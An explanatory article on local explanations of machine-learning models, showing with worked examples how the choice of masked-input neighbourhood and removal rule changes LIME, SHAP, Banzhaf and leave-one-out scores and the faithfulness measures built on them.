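# Explaining a model over randomly masked inputs: how the choice of neighbourhood shapes explanations and faithfulness scores

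## What is a neighbourhood of masked inputs?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output for one input, such as why it rejected a loan application or scored a film review as positive. People want these explanations because modern models, especially neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to interpret directly. A common way to produce one is to build a simple function that approximates the model near that input, and interpret that function instead.

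*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of its test posts right, but LIME's explanation of one post put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that was not apparent from its accuracy.

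A neighbourhood of masked inputs is the set of versions of an input, such as a sentence, that have some words blanked out, with a probability attached to each version. These versions are the usual choice for what counts as "near" a sentence, which is less obvious than what counts as near a house price.

### One sentence, 64 versions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment model reads the sentence and returns a number, which is higher for more positive text. Each of the six words can be kept or removed, and a *mask* records these choices as a list of six entries, with 1 for a kept word and 0 for a removed word. (Some papers use the opposite coding.) The mask (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the sentence unchanged, and (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) removes "never". There are 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, and so 64 versions of the sentence.

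The model accepts any text, but if the sentence is fixed and only the mask varies, it becomes a function on 64 points, one for each mask. This *masked function* is F(m) = f(x_m), where f is the model, x is the sentence and x_m is the sentence under mask m. Its value at each mask is the model's score for the altered sentence, so the whole function fits in a table of 64 rows. Kang and colleagues describe the row where "never" is masked and the score drops from positive to negative.

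The masked units are called *features*, and they can be words, sentences, documents that a search system has retrieved for a language model, patches of an image or columns in a table. The model can be a classifier or any other model whose output can be reduced to a number. For models that write text, Kang and colleagues measure how probable the model's original answer to the full input remains when parts of the input are missing.

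The table of values grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features give about a million masks, and Kang and colleagues work with inputs of around a thousand features, which have too many masks for any computer to run the model on them all. In practice, an explainer runs the model on a sample of masks and infers the values for the rest.

The masked function can only capture behaviour that depends on whether the chosen features are present or absent, a limitation that Ribeiro and colleagues point out. Suppose a model labels photographs as "retro" whenever they have a sepia tint. Hiding one region after another will not reveal this rule, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

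### What stands in for a missing feature

Most models cannot simply do without an input. A loan model with a slot for income expects a number in that slot, and an image model expects a value for every pixel. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put it, removing a feature therefore takes a convention, and they found a wide range of conventions across the 26 explanation methods they examined. Such a convention is a *removal rule*. The main ones are these:

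| Removal rule | What the model gets in place of the feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No input at all; the computation skips the feature | Attention masking, which drops an image patch inside a transformer network |
| Zero | The number 0 | Occlusion, which blanks out parts of an image |
| Default value | A fixed value of the user's choice, such as the feature's average | LIME for images, which turns regions grey |
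| Placeholder | A special token that marks a gap in the text | SPEX, for the words of a sentence |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same region | Meaningful Perturbations, a method for images |
| Draws from the data | Values from other examples, with an average over the resulting outputs | KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values |
| Draws that fit the rest | Values that are plausible given the features that stay | FIDO-CA, which fills image gaps with a generative model |

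Another option is to train a separate model without the feature. This requires no stand-in for the feature, but the prediction no longer comes from the model being explained.

These rules put different questions to the model. Set an applicant's income to zero, and the loan model scores a person who earns nothing. Average its output over incomes drawn from the dataset, and the result is closer to a score for a person whose income is unknown. The gap between the two can be large, and neither is a mistake. (Some rules also produce inputs unlike any the model met in training, which is a problem of its own.)

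Covert and colleagues add the test that a removed feature's original value should make no difference to the output. Some popular rules fail this test. Blurring fails because a mountain is still recognisable after a good deal of blurring. LIME's rule for tabular data fails less obviously, because it replaces a value with a random draw that must differ from the original, so the replacement still carries a little information about the original.

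The masking rule can vary even within one application. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares four rules: a "black" fill, a "white" fill, the minimum intensity of each image, and attention masking. On the scans' standardised intensity scale, the black and white fills were −10 and +10, both outside the range found in the test images. A reader told only that the researchers "masked 30% of the image" therefore cannot tell what input the network received.

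### Which masks, and how often

The second part of a neighbourhood is the probability of each mask. The simplest choice is *uniform masks*, where each of the 64 masks has probability 1/64. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each word to decide whether to keep it. With a biased coin that keeps each word independently with *keep probability* p, a mask that keeps k of the six words has probability p^k(1 − p)^(6−k).

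In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) define a neighbourhood in this explicit way. Their features are yes-or-no facts about a case, such as whether a loan applicant has ten years of credit history. An input that differs from the original in h of those facts has probability proportional to e^(−σh), where the user chooses σ. At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and as σ grows, the probability concentrates around the original. If we treat a changed fact as a removed feature, this is the biased coin again, with keep probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). For a six-feature input, σ = 2 gives a p of about 0.88, and the unaltered input has 47% of the probability, compared with 1.6% under uniform masks.

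LIME's neighbourhood is more complicated because it depends on two steps, sampling and weighting. LIME first picks at random how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. It therefore produces five-word versions of our sentence about as often as three-word versions, even though there are only six possible five-word versions and twenty three-word ones. It then gives each sampled version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The fit depends on the sampling frequency multiplied by the weight, so that product defines the real neighbourhood.

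A description of a neighbourhood of masked inputs has to state both the mask distribution and the removal rule. The removal rule determines the masked function. For example, deleting "never" and replacing it with a placeholder produce different texts, which may get different scores from the model. The mask distribution determines how much each score counts, without changing the scores themselves.

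### Fitting the simple function

The simple function that imitates the masked function is a *surrogate*. Often it is linear in the mask:

g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆m₆

Each word that stays adds its weight to the surrogate's prediction, and the weights also serve as an explanation. A list of such scores, one per feature, is called an *attribution*. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surrogates from attributions by what a user can do with them. A surrogate gives a prediction for any altered input, which the user can compare with the model's own, but a list of scores alone doesn't include a rule for turning the scores into a prediction.

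A linear surrogate cannot capture how "never" and "fails" combine in our sentence. Both words are negative, but together they make a positive phrase. This is an *interaction*, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Kang and colleagues report that methods with one score per word assign positive sentiment to both words. A richer surrogate could include a term that applies only when neither word is masked.

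Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this recipe into a general definition, which they call *local function approximation*. Let f be the model, x₀ the input to explain, and G a class of functions simple enough to read. Let ξ be random noise from a distribution Z, which alters x₀. The explanation is the function g* in G with the smallest expected loss:

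$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

For our sentence, the noise ξ is the random mask. We draw a mask, build the altered sentence, and square the difference between the model's score F(m) and the surrogate's score g(m). We average this over many masks and pick the surrogate with the lowest average. The one condition Han and colleagues put on the loss ℓ is that its expected value must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input the distribution can produce.

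Under this definition, four choices determine an explanation: the simple class G, the neighbourhood distribution Z, the loss ℓ, and the operation that combines the input with the noise. With masks and the zero rule, the operation is multiplication, since multiplying a feature by 1 leaves it unchanged and multiplying it by 0 removes it. Under any other removal rule, the operation is the rule itself.

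The idea goes back to LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". They chose the surrogate that minimised a distance-weighted loss plus a complexity penalty. In their text experiments, the penalty was a cap on the number of words with a nonzero weight. Han and colleagues credit them with this perspective but object to parts of the method. The LIME implementations that Han and colleagues knew of held out no altered inputs to check the fit, so a surrogate could fit a small sample of masks but match the model poorly on others.

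They also object that LIME's surrogate takes a string of zeros and ones, while the model may take pixels or other continuous values, so strictly speaking one cannot approximate the other. This objection is fair if the surrogate is meant to approximate the model itself. It doesn't apply if the target is the masked function, which also takes a mask as input, but then the surrogate describes the model's behaviour only on inputs produced by the removal rule.

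### The alternative: a little noise everywhere

Masking is one of two common ways to define a neighbourhood. The other adds a small random number to each feature, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The altered input is x₀ + ξ, where ξ is the noise, and the standard deviation of the noise sets the size of the neighbourhood. C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, fits its linear surrogate to these noisy inputs. SmoothGrad uses the same kind of neighbourhood and averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of an input.

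Gaussian noise changes every feature slightly, whereas a mask leaves some features unchanged and removes the others. For an applicant with an income of 50,000, a Gaussian neighbourhood might contain incomes of 49,700 and 50,400. In a masked neighbourhood, the income is either 50,000 or a value the removal rule supplies.

Each neighbourhood can therefore miss an effect that the other detects. Suppose a loan model's score rises with income up to 30,000 and is flat above that. Adding small noise to an income of 50,000 doesn't change the score, but setting the income to zero changes it a lot. The reverse happens in a simplified version of a case from Han and colleagues, where the model is sin(x) and the input is x₀ = π. Under the zero rule, the masked function takes the values sin(π) and sin(0), which are both 0, so the feature looks irrelevant. But the sine curve is at its steepest at π, so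 even slight noise changes the output.

Text offers less choice. A word is either present or absent and can't be changed by a small amount, so Han and colleagues rule continuous noise invalid for binary inputs. One can add noise to the vectors that represent words inside a network, but the features are then coordinates of those vectors, not the words a reader sees.

### Faithful on which inputs?

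An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does. A small example shows the problem with asking whether an explanation is faithful. Four words of the sentence stay in place, while "never" and "fails" can each be kept or deleted. The model's scores below are invented.

| Version of the sentence | Model | Narrow surrogate | Broad surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
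| Her acting fails to impress | −2 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Her acting never to impress | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Her acting to impress | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |

Both surrogates are linear. The narrow one, with weights of 4 for "never" and 3 for "fails", perfectly fits the original and the two versions with one word missing. If we add the version with both words missing and count all four equally, its mean squared error rises from zero to 6.25, which is worse than always guessing the model's average score (2.19). The broad surrogate, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, is the best linear fit to all four versions, with a mean squared error of 1.56, but its predictions are off by 1.25 on every version, including the original.

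We can't say which of the two surrogates is faithful until we specify which inputs count and how much. Each surrogate is the best available description of the same model on its own set of inputs, yet they disagree on how far "never" outweighs "fails". Han and colleagues conclude more generally that looking for the "best" explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

Measures of faithfulness depend on which inputs are used. For surrogates, Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness as the loss between model and explanation over "a set of inputs of interest", which the evaluator must choose. For attributions, they warn that the baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature, has a significant effect on the result. *Infidelity*, a common error score for attributions, is an average over random changes to the input. Its formula, given in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria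 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), includes the distribution of those changes, so the score cannot be computed without specifying that distribution.

Recent work often acknowledges this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), which tests explanations of image models, argues that any distribution of altered inputs biases the evaluation in some direction, so it presents its scores as faithfulness under one image-specific protocol.

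## How does the choice of masks change the explanation?

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the weights of "never" and "fails" differ between the narrow and broad surrogates, although both surrogates use the same model scores. Both pairs of weights come from one formula, which computes the best linear surrogate from a masked function and a set of keep probabilities.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who earn something together. A game assigns a worth to every possible coalition of players. If the players are features and the worth is the model's output, the game is a masked function. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived the best simple approximation of a game when some coalitions are more likely than others. They built on Hammer and Holzman, who had solved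 the case where all coalitions count equally, and Ding and colleagues, who had solved the case where players join independently of one another.

### From keep probabilities to weights

Suppose we keep each feature i independently with probability pᵢ, where 0 < pᵢ < 1. We want the linear surrogate g whose weights w₀, w₁, …, wₙ minimize the expected squared error against the masked function F, E[(F(m) − g(m))²].

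It helps to subtract from each mask entry its average, which gives mᵢ − pᵢ. These centred entries average zero. Because the features come and go independently, the product of two different centred entries also averages zero, so no feature's presence carries information about another's. The square of a centred entry averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Least squares then reduces to a separate calculation for each feature:

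$$w_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[F(m)\,(m_i - p_i)]}{p_i(1 - p_i)}$$

Now split the numerator by whether feature i is present. It is present with probability pᵢ, and then the factor mᵢ − pᵢ equals 1 − pᵢ. It is missing with probability 1 − pᵢ, and then the factor equals −pᵢ. Both cases contribute the product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which cancels the denominator and leaves

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[F(m) \mid m_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[F(m) \mid m_i = 0]$$

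The weight is the model's average output with the feature minus its average output without it.

The last step is to look at the average output as a function of the keep probabilities. Write F̄(p₁, …, pₙ) for E[F(m)]. Game theorists call F̄ the *multilinear extension* of F. It equals F wherever every keep probability is 0 or 1, and it interpolates between those values everywhere else. If we hold the other probabilities fixed and vary only pᵢ, we get

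$$\bar F = p_i\,\mathbb{E}[F(m) \mid m_i = 1] + (1 - p_i)\,\mathbb{E}[F(m) \mid m_i = 0]$$

This is a straight line in pᵢ, and its slope is exactly the difference that defines wᵢ. So the surrogate's weight for feature i is the partial derivative of the multilinear extension, taken at the chosen keep probabilities:

$$w_i = \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial p_i}(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The intercept w₀ makes the surrogate's average equal the model's average. The surrogate is then g(m) = F̄(p) + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − pᵢ), which is the tangent plane to F̄ at the point p, so choosing a mask distribution of this kind means choosing where to take the tangent.

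We can check this on the sentence. Let p be the keep probability of "never" and q that of "fails", and keep the other four words in place. The invented scores were 2 with both words present, −2 with "fails" alone, −1 with "never" alone and 0 with neither. Averaging gives

F̄(p, q) = 2pq − 2(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = 5pq − p − 2q

The slope for "never" is 5q − 1 and the slope for "fails" is 5p − 2. When p and q are both 1/2, the slopes are 1.5 and 0.5, which are the broad surrogate's weights. As p and q approach 1, the slopes approach 4 and 3, the narrow surrogate's weights. When p and q are both 0.3, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, so a surrogate fitted there would show "fails" as a negative word, even though the model is the same in every case.

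### When the choice matters

The slope for "never" depends on how often "fails" is kept, but not on how often "never" itself is kept. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) points out that, for any masked function, masking one input more often can change the other inputs' slopes but not its own.

The number 5 in both slopes is the interaction between the two words: the score with both present, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither, or 2 + 1 + 2 + 0. Without it, the slopes would be constants. That is true in general. If a masked function has no interactions, it is already linear in the mask, and every choice of keep probabilities returns the same weights. If it has interactions, moving the keep probabilities changes each feature's weight by an amount that depends only on that feature's interactions and on how far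 the other probabilities moved. Marichal and Mathonet give the exact conversion. Two people who explain the same prediction with different keep probabilities and get different weights have therefore learned something about the model, namely that the features interact. (Sampling error can produce a gap too, if they used few masks.)

Independent masks also ensure that a surrogate using only some of the features gives them the same weights as the full surrogate does, because the omitted features are uncorrelated with the included ones. LIME usually shows only a handful of words. This limit would not distort their weights if the masks were independent, but LIME's masks for text are not independent.

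### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values

When feature i is added to a subset of the other features, game theorists call the resulting change in the output the *marginal contribution* of i to that subset. The slope, which is the surrogate's weight for i, equals i's average marginal contribution over random subsets that include each other feature j with probability pⱼ. Several well-known scores are also average marginal contributions and differ only in how they draw the subset.

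When every keep probability is 1/2, all subsets of the other features are equally likely, and the slope is the *Banzhaf value*, which Banzhaf proposed as a measure of voting power. Hammer and Holzman showed that the Banzhaf value is also the slope of a least-squares fit, so anyone who fits a plain linear surrogate to uniform masks is estimating Banzhaf values.

As the keep probabilities approach 1, the subset almost always contains all the other features, so the slope approaches the output on the full input minus the output with only feature i missing. This difference is the *leave-one-out* score. (At exactly 1, only one mask is possible, so no slope can be fitted.) Longer inputs need keep probabilities closer to 1 to get near this limit. With 100 features and a keep probability of 0.99, about 37% of masks remove nothing, 37% remove one feature and 26% remove two or more.

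Han and colleagues derive the leave-one-out score, which they call occlusion, differently. In their masks, a single 1 marks the feature to remove, whereas in the other methods a 1 marks a feature to keep. Their surrogate also approximates the drop in output instead of the output itself. When their masks are converted to the other methods' convention, the altered inputs are those with one feature missing.

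As the keep probabilities instead approach 0, the slope becomes the change from adding feature i to an otherwise fully masked input. For our sentence, this gives −1 for "never" and −2 for "fails", whereas leave-one-out gives both words positive scores.

The *Shapley value* is not the slope at any particular keep probability. Its usual definition is a feature's average marginal contribution when we add the features one at a time in random order. To connect it to the slopes, give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected marginal contribution of i at that moment is therefore the slope with all keep probabilities equal to t. Averaging over arrival times gives

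$$\text{Shapley value of } i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial p_i}(p, \dots, p)\, dp$$

The Shapley value is the average of the surrogate's weight over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1, with the same probability for every feature. Marichal and Mathonet also show that if each feature has its own keep probability, and we average over all of them separately, we get the Banzhaf value back. The two scores therefore differ in whether all features share one unknown keep probability or each has its own.

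### Three features and a majority vote

A small example separates the scores. Suppose a filter flags a message when at least two of three suspicious words are present. Its masked function is

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − 2x₁x₂x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three mask entries. The output is 1 if two or three words are present and 0 otherwise. Marichal and Mathonet use the same function as their example, as a vote among three people.

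The slope for the first word is p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃, the probability that exactly one of the other two words is present. The first word affects the outcome only in that case. If all three words are kept with the same probability p, each word's slope is 2p(1 − p).

| Choice of masks | Score of each word | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (p → 1) | 0 | Does the output change if this word alone goes missing? |
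| Keep probability 0.9 | 0.18 | How much does the word change the output, on average, if each other word is missing one time in ten? |
| Uniform masks (Banzhaf value) | 0.5 | How much does it change the output, on average, if every subset of the other words is equally likely? |
| Average over all p (Shapley value) | 1/3 | What is the word's share of the total change in output, if the words arrive in random order? |

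A user who saw only the leave-one-out scores might conclude that none of the three words matters. Each score is correctly zero, since deleting any one word leaves a majority in place, but the scores don't show the effect of deleting two. The Banzhaf values reflect the output's dependence on the words but sum to 1.5, although the output changes by only 1 between the empty and the full message. Only the Shapley values sum to that change, which makes them a natural choice for dividing up a prediction. That doesn't make 1/3 a better prediction of the effect of deleting a word, since no deletion changes this filter's output by 1/3.

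The mask distribution also changes the interactions in the explanation. A surrogate with an added term for each pair of words gives the first two words an interaction of 1 − 2p₃, where p₃ is the probability of keeping the third word. When p₃ is 0.9, the interaction is −0.8, because the third word is usually present and only one of the other two is needed for a majority. When p₃ is 0.1, it is +0.8, because the third word is usually missing and both of the others are needed. Under uniform masks the interaction is zero, so the explanation shows no pairwise interaction even though the model's output depends on whether at least two words are present.

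The integral for the Shapley value averages the weights of many surrogates, each fitted at its own p. If we instead pick p at random for each mask and fit one surrogate to all the masks, the majority function gives a weight of 0.4, not 1/3. This happens because the features are no longer independent when p varies from mask to mask. If the first two words are present, p was probably high, so the third word is probably present too. The weights then no longer separate in the way the derivation needs.

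### Shapley values from a single fit

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 method, avoids fitting many surrogates by using one regression with unusual weights. Marichal and Mathonet credit the underlying result to earlier work by Charnes and colleagues, who looked for the additive game closest to a given game, requiring the players' shares to sum to the total. With one set of weights on the coalitions, the solution is the Shapley value.

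For an input with M features, those weights are the *Shapley kernel*. A mask that keeps k features gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\, k\,(M - k)}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of masks that keep k features, so the kernel divides the weight for each size equally among the masks of that size, and it gives more weight to sizes near 0 and M. At k = 0 and k = M the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the fully masked input and on the original. The first condition fixes the intercept at F(0, …, 0). The second then forces the surrogate's weights to sum to F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0), which is the sum constraint in Charnes and colleagues' version.

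For "never" and "fails", the intercept is 0 and the weights must sum to 2. The two remaining masks keep one word each and have equal kernel weight, and the model's scores there are −1 and −2. Without the constraint on their sum, the weights would equal these scores and sum to −3. To make them sum to 2, least squares raises both by 2.5, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. These are the Shapley values. They equal the Banzhaf values because, with two features, the slope is linear in p, so its average over the interval (the Shapley value) equals its value at the midpoint (the Banzhaf value). With three features the two can differ, as they do for the majority function.

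The sum constraint strongly affects the weights this method produces. Without it, a surrogate with a free intercept, fitted to the majority function on the six masks that keep one or two words, gives each word a weight of 1, three times its Shapley value. The surrogate fits those masks perfectly because the output rises from 0 to 1 as the number of words goes from one to two. But it predicts −1 for the empty message and 2 for the full one.

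Implementations differ in how they treat the two infinite weights. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) samples the number of removed features x in proportion to 1/((x + 1)(M − x + 1)), which is always finite. With 100 features, about 19% of the samples are then either the original or the fully masked input, where the exact method has a constraint.

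### What LIME samples

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the weight that LIME's released code puts on each mask of a text:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{k/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where d is the number of distinct words in the text, k is the number that stay, and ν is a width with a default of 0.25. This is the *exponential kernel*. The expression in brackets is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask, so the weight depends only on how many words are missing. It falls from 1 for the full text to about 0.5 with half the words gone and 0.0003 with all of them gone.

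Before this weighting, LIME samples images and text differently. In their proof that LIME is a case of local function approximation, Han and colleagues assume that each feature is independently kept or removed with probability 1/2. The code does this for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes how it divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, keeps each patch with probability 1/2, and fills each removed patch with its own average colour.

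The text code instead starts by drawing the number of words to remove, which is always at least one. A feature is a distinct word, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten are removed together. Since the number of missing words varies widely from sample to sample, a sample that keeps one word is more likely to keep others, and the formula for independent masks does not apply.

The difference is large enough to change an explanation. Suppose LIME explains the same masked function, the majority function of three features, for an image and for a text, with the same kernel at its default width. If the features are image regions, coin tosses give each region a weight of about 0.45, not far from the Banzhaf value. If they are the words of a three-word text, the text code gives each word a weight close to 1. Its draws include only texts with two words, one word or none, and the kernel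 makes the empty texts negligible, so the fit depends on the step from one word to two, where the output jumps from 0 to 1. (The code also adds the original text to its sample once, which has almost no effect among 5,000 samples.)

Other researchers have also modified LIME. Sevillano-García and colleagues draw the number of features to remove from an exponential distribution, so small removals are the most common, and they use Euclidean instead of cosine distance. Because versions differ in this way, the name "LIME" alone is not enough to identify the mask distribution used in a paper.

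The width ν also affects the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document against ν and found it negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they call the default unsatisfactory in many respects. For a text of 100 distinct words, narrowing ν from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the weighted average number of words present from about 70 to about 85. A sign change over this range is not surprising, given that the weight of "fails" changes sign at a keep probability of 0.4 in our four-row example.

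They also prove that, for linear models and simple decision trees, LIME gives large weights to the words that matter. With enough samples, they show, the weights settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the document and LIME's settings. Their proof requires far more samples than is practical, since at the default width the number contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, but the weights may well settle with far fewer samples.

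### Which masks dominate with 100 features

Most mask distributions give every mask noticeable weight when there are three or six features, but with 100 features, different distributions concentrate on almost entirely different masks. The table below shows the share of the total weight that falls on masks of various sizes, including for LIME's kernel at its default width. The shares for the Shapley kernel exclude the two masks with infinite weight.

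| Mask distribution | Average number present | 45 to 55 present | 90 or more present | Exactly 1 or 99 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform masks | 50 | 73% | almost never | almost never |
| Keep probability 0.9 | 90 | almost never | 58% | 0.03% |
| LIME, image code | 51 | 73% | almost never | almost never |
| LIME, text code | 70 | 11% | 20% | 2% |
| Shapley kernel | 50 | 4% | 29% | 20% |

The first row follows from the binomial distribution. If a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each of the 100 features, the number kept has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so 73% of masks keep between 45 and 55. The chance of keeping 90 or more is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Every mask is equally likely, but about 10²⁹ masks keep exactly 50 features while only 100 keep 99, so nearly complete inputs are almost never sampled.

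LIME's kernel cannot correct this for images. It gives a nearly complete image about twice the weight of a half-masked one, which makes no difference if the sample contains none. Of the 1,000 altered images that the code generates by default, about one will have 66 or more of its 100 regions intact. The weighting raises the average number of intact regions from 50 to 51. For text, the sampler produces masks of every size, so the sample includes nearly complete texts that the kernel can weight more heavily.

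The Shapley kernel gives masks the same average size as uniform masks do, but it puts the most weight on the smallest and largest sizes, which are the rarest under uniform masks. The total weight on masks that keep k of the 100 features is proportional to 1/(k(100 − k)). Masks that keep a single feature, or all but one, get about 20% of the total weight, while the eleven sizes from 45 to 55 together get 4%. These percentages describe how much each squared error counts in the regression, and they don't translate directly into influence on the Shapley value. The Shapley value can also be defined by adding features in random order. The number of features already present when feature i is added is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so each size gets 1%. Both calculations give the same values, and in both, inputs with very few or very many features count much more than they do under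 uniform masks, where they have almost no effect.

For an image model, whether the explanation is meaningful depends on how the model responds to half-masked pictures. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) distinguishes two outcomes. If the model still responds to the object when a random half of the patches is missing, its output varies from sample to sample, and a linear fit can identify which patches matter. If the half-masked images all get nearly the same score, the regression has almost no variation to explain, and its weights become less meaningful as the number of patches grows. The outcome depends on both the model and the picture.

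## Is a neighbourhood of masked inputs local?

With 100 features and uniform masks, a typical masked input is missing about half of the original features. People still call explanations based on such inputs "local", which can mean two things. The explanation may be about a single prediction, such as why a model rejected a particular applicant, rather than about the model's predictions in general. It may also describe the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original, such as applicants with slightly different incomes.

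A masked neighbourhood always concerns one prediction, because every input in it is a copy of the same original with some parts masked. But these copies are often not close to the original.

Closeness is what much of the literature asks for. *ABLE* (2025), a method for fitting local models, requires an explanation to capture the model's behaviour in the "immediate vicinity" of the input. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, give the usual measure, *neighbourhood fidelity*:

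$$\mathrm{NF}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\big]$$

Here x is an input from the data distribution D, g_x is its explanation and N_x is its neighbourhood. A lower value means a better fit. The formula allows N_x to be a distribution over masks, but the most common choice is Gaussian noise centred on x.

### How far away is a masked input?

A mask either keeps a feature or replaces it with its stand-in. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) describe the possible masked inputs as the corners of a box, with the original at one corner and the fully masked input at the opposite one. On ImageNet images, they found that LIME's samples lay about 0.7‖x‖ from the original x, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values.

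A short calculation gives the same figure. Let r be the fully masked input and p the probability of keeping each feature. Each feature is masked with probability 1 − p, which adds the squared difference between its values in x and r to the squared distance from x. The average squared distance is therefore (1 − p)‖x − r‖². If masked patches turn black, r is zero, and with p = 1/2 the root-mean-square distance is 0.71‖x‖.

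### A model with a boundary at zero

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, show what this does to an explanation. Their model has two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They vary x₁ while holding x₂ at 2, which makes the output 8 to the right of the boundary and −4 to the left. If "local" means nearby, x₁ should matter a lot when it is 0.01, where a tiny change flips the output, and hardly at all when it is 2. But LIME and SHAP (Shapley values with replacement values from the whole dataset) give x₁ a constant score on each side, however close the input is to the boundary.

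For SHAP, we can check this by hand. The stand-ins come from a standard normal distribution. With both features removed, the average output is 0.5. Keeping only a positive x₁ gives 2, keeping only x₂ = 2 also gives 2, and keeping both gives 8. Adding x₁ therefore raises the output by 1.5 if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, for an average of 3.75. The calculation uses the sign of x₁ but not its size, and the same steps give −3.75 to the left of the boundary.

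These scores correctly explain why this prediction differs from an average one, since an x₁ of 2 puts the input on the high side of the boundary just as an x₁ of 0.01 does. They are wrong only if they are used to predict the effect of a small change.

LIME is supposed to give nearby samples more weight, but its version for tables measures nearness by the number of features kept. It sorts each column into ranges and treats a feature as kept if the sampled value falls in the same range as the original. The size of the changes to the other features does not affect the weight. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that, for an original of (1, 1, 1), the sample (1, 1, 10000) can get more weight than (1, 2, 2), because it changes only one feature.

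### Bringing the reference data closer

Their alternative, *Neighbourhood SHAP*, keeps the masks and the Shapley formula but changes the removal rule. SHAP replaces removed features with values from the whole dataset, weighted equally. Neighbourhood SHAP gives each reference example a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original on the removed features and σ is a bandwidth that the user sets. The values that replace an applicant's income then come mostly from people with similar incomes.

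This gives the expected scores in the two-variable model. At x₁ = 2 with a small bandwidth, nearly all the weight falls on reference examples with a positive x₁, so replacing x₁ barely changes the output and x₁'s score is close to zero. Near the boundary, the reference examples fall on both sides, so the score is large.

The bandwidth σ has no natural setting. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average over the neighbourhood, so they all shrink to zero as σ does. For very large σ, they become ordinary SHAP scores. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which takes little extra computation because changing the bandwidth only reweights model outputs the user already has.

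Their experiments on real data show how much an explanation can depend on σ. In one, they explained a model's prediction of daily bike rentals for a hot day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, since people generally rent more bikes in warm weather, but with a small bandwidth the score was negative. In the data, temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall and −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is weak, so the sign change is plausible but not well supported.

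They also tested how well the explanations predicted the model's output on altered inputs, giving more weight to inputs near the original. Small bandwidths did better in small neighbourhoods on all four datasets, which is unsurprising because the method gets its reference values there. The advantage was smaller on datasets with more features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring meaningful distances in many dimensions. This is a serious limit for texts and images, which can have hundreds of features.

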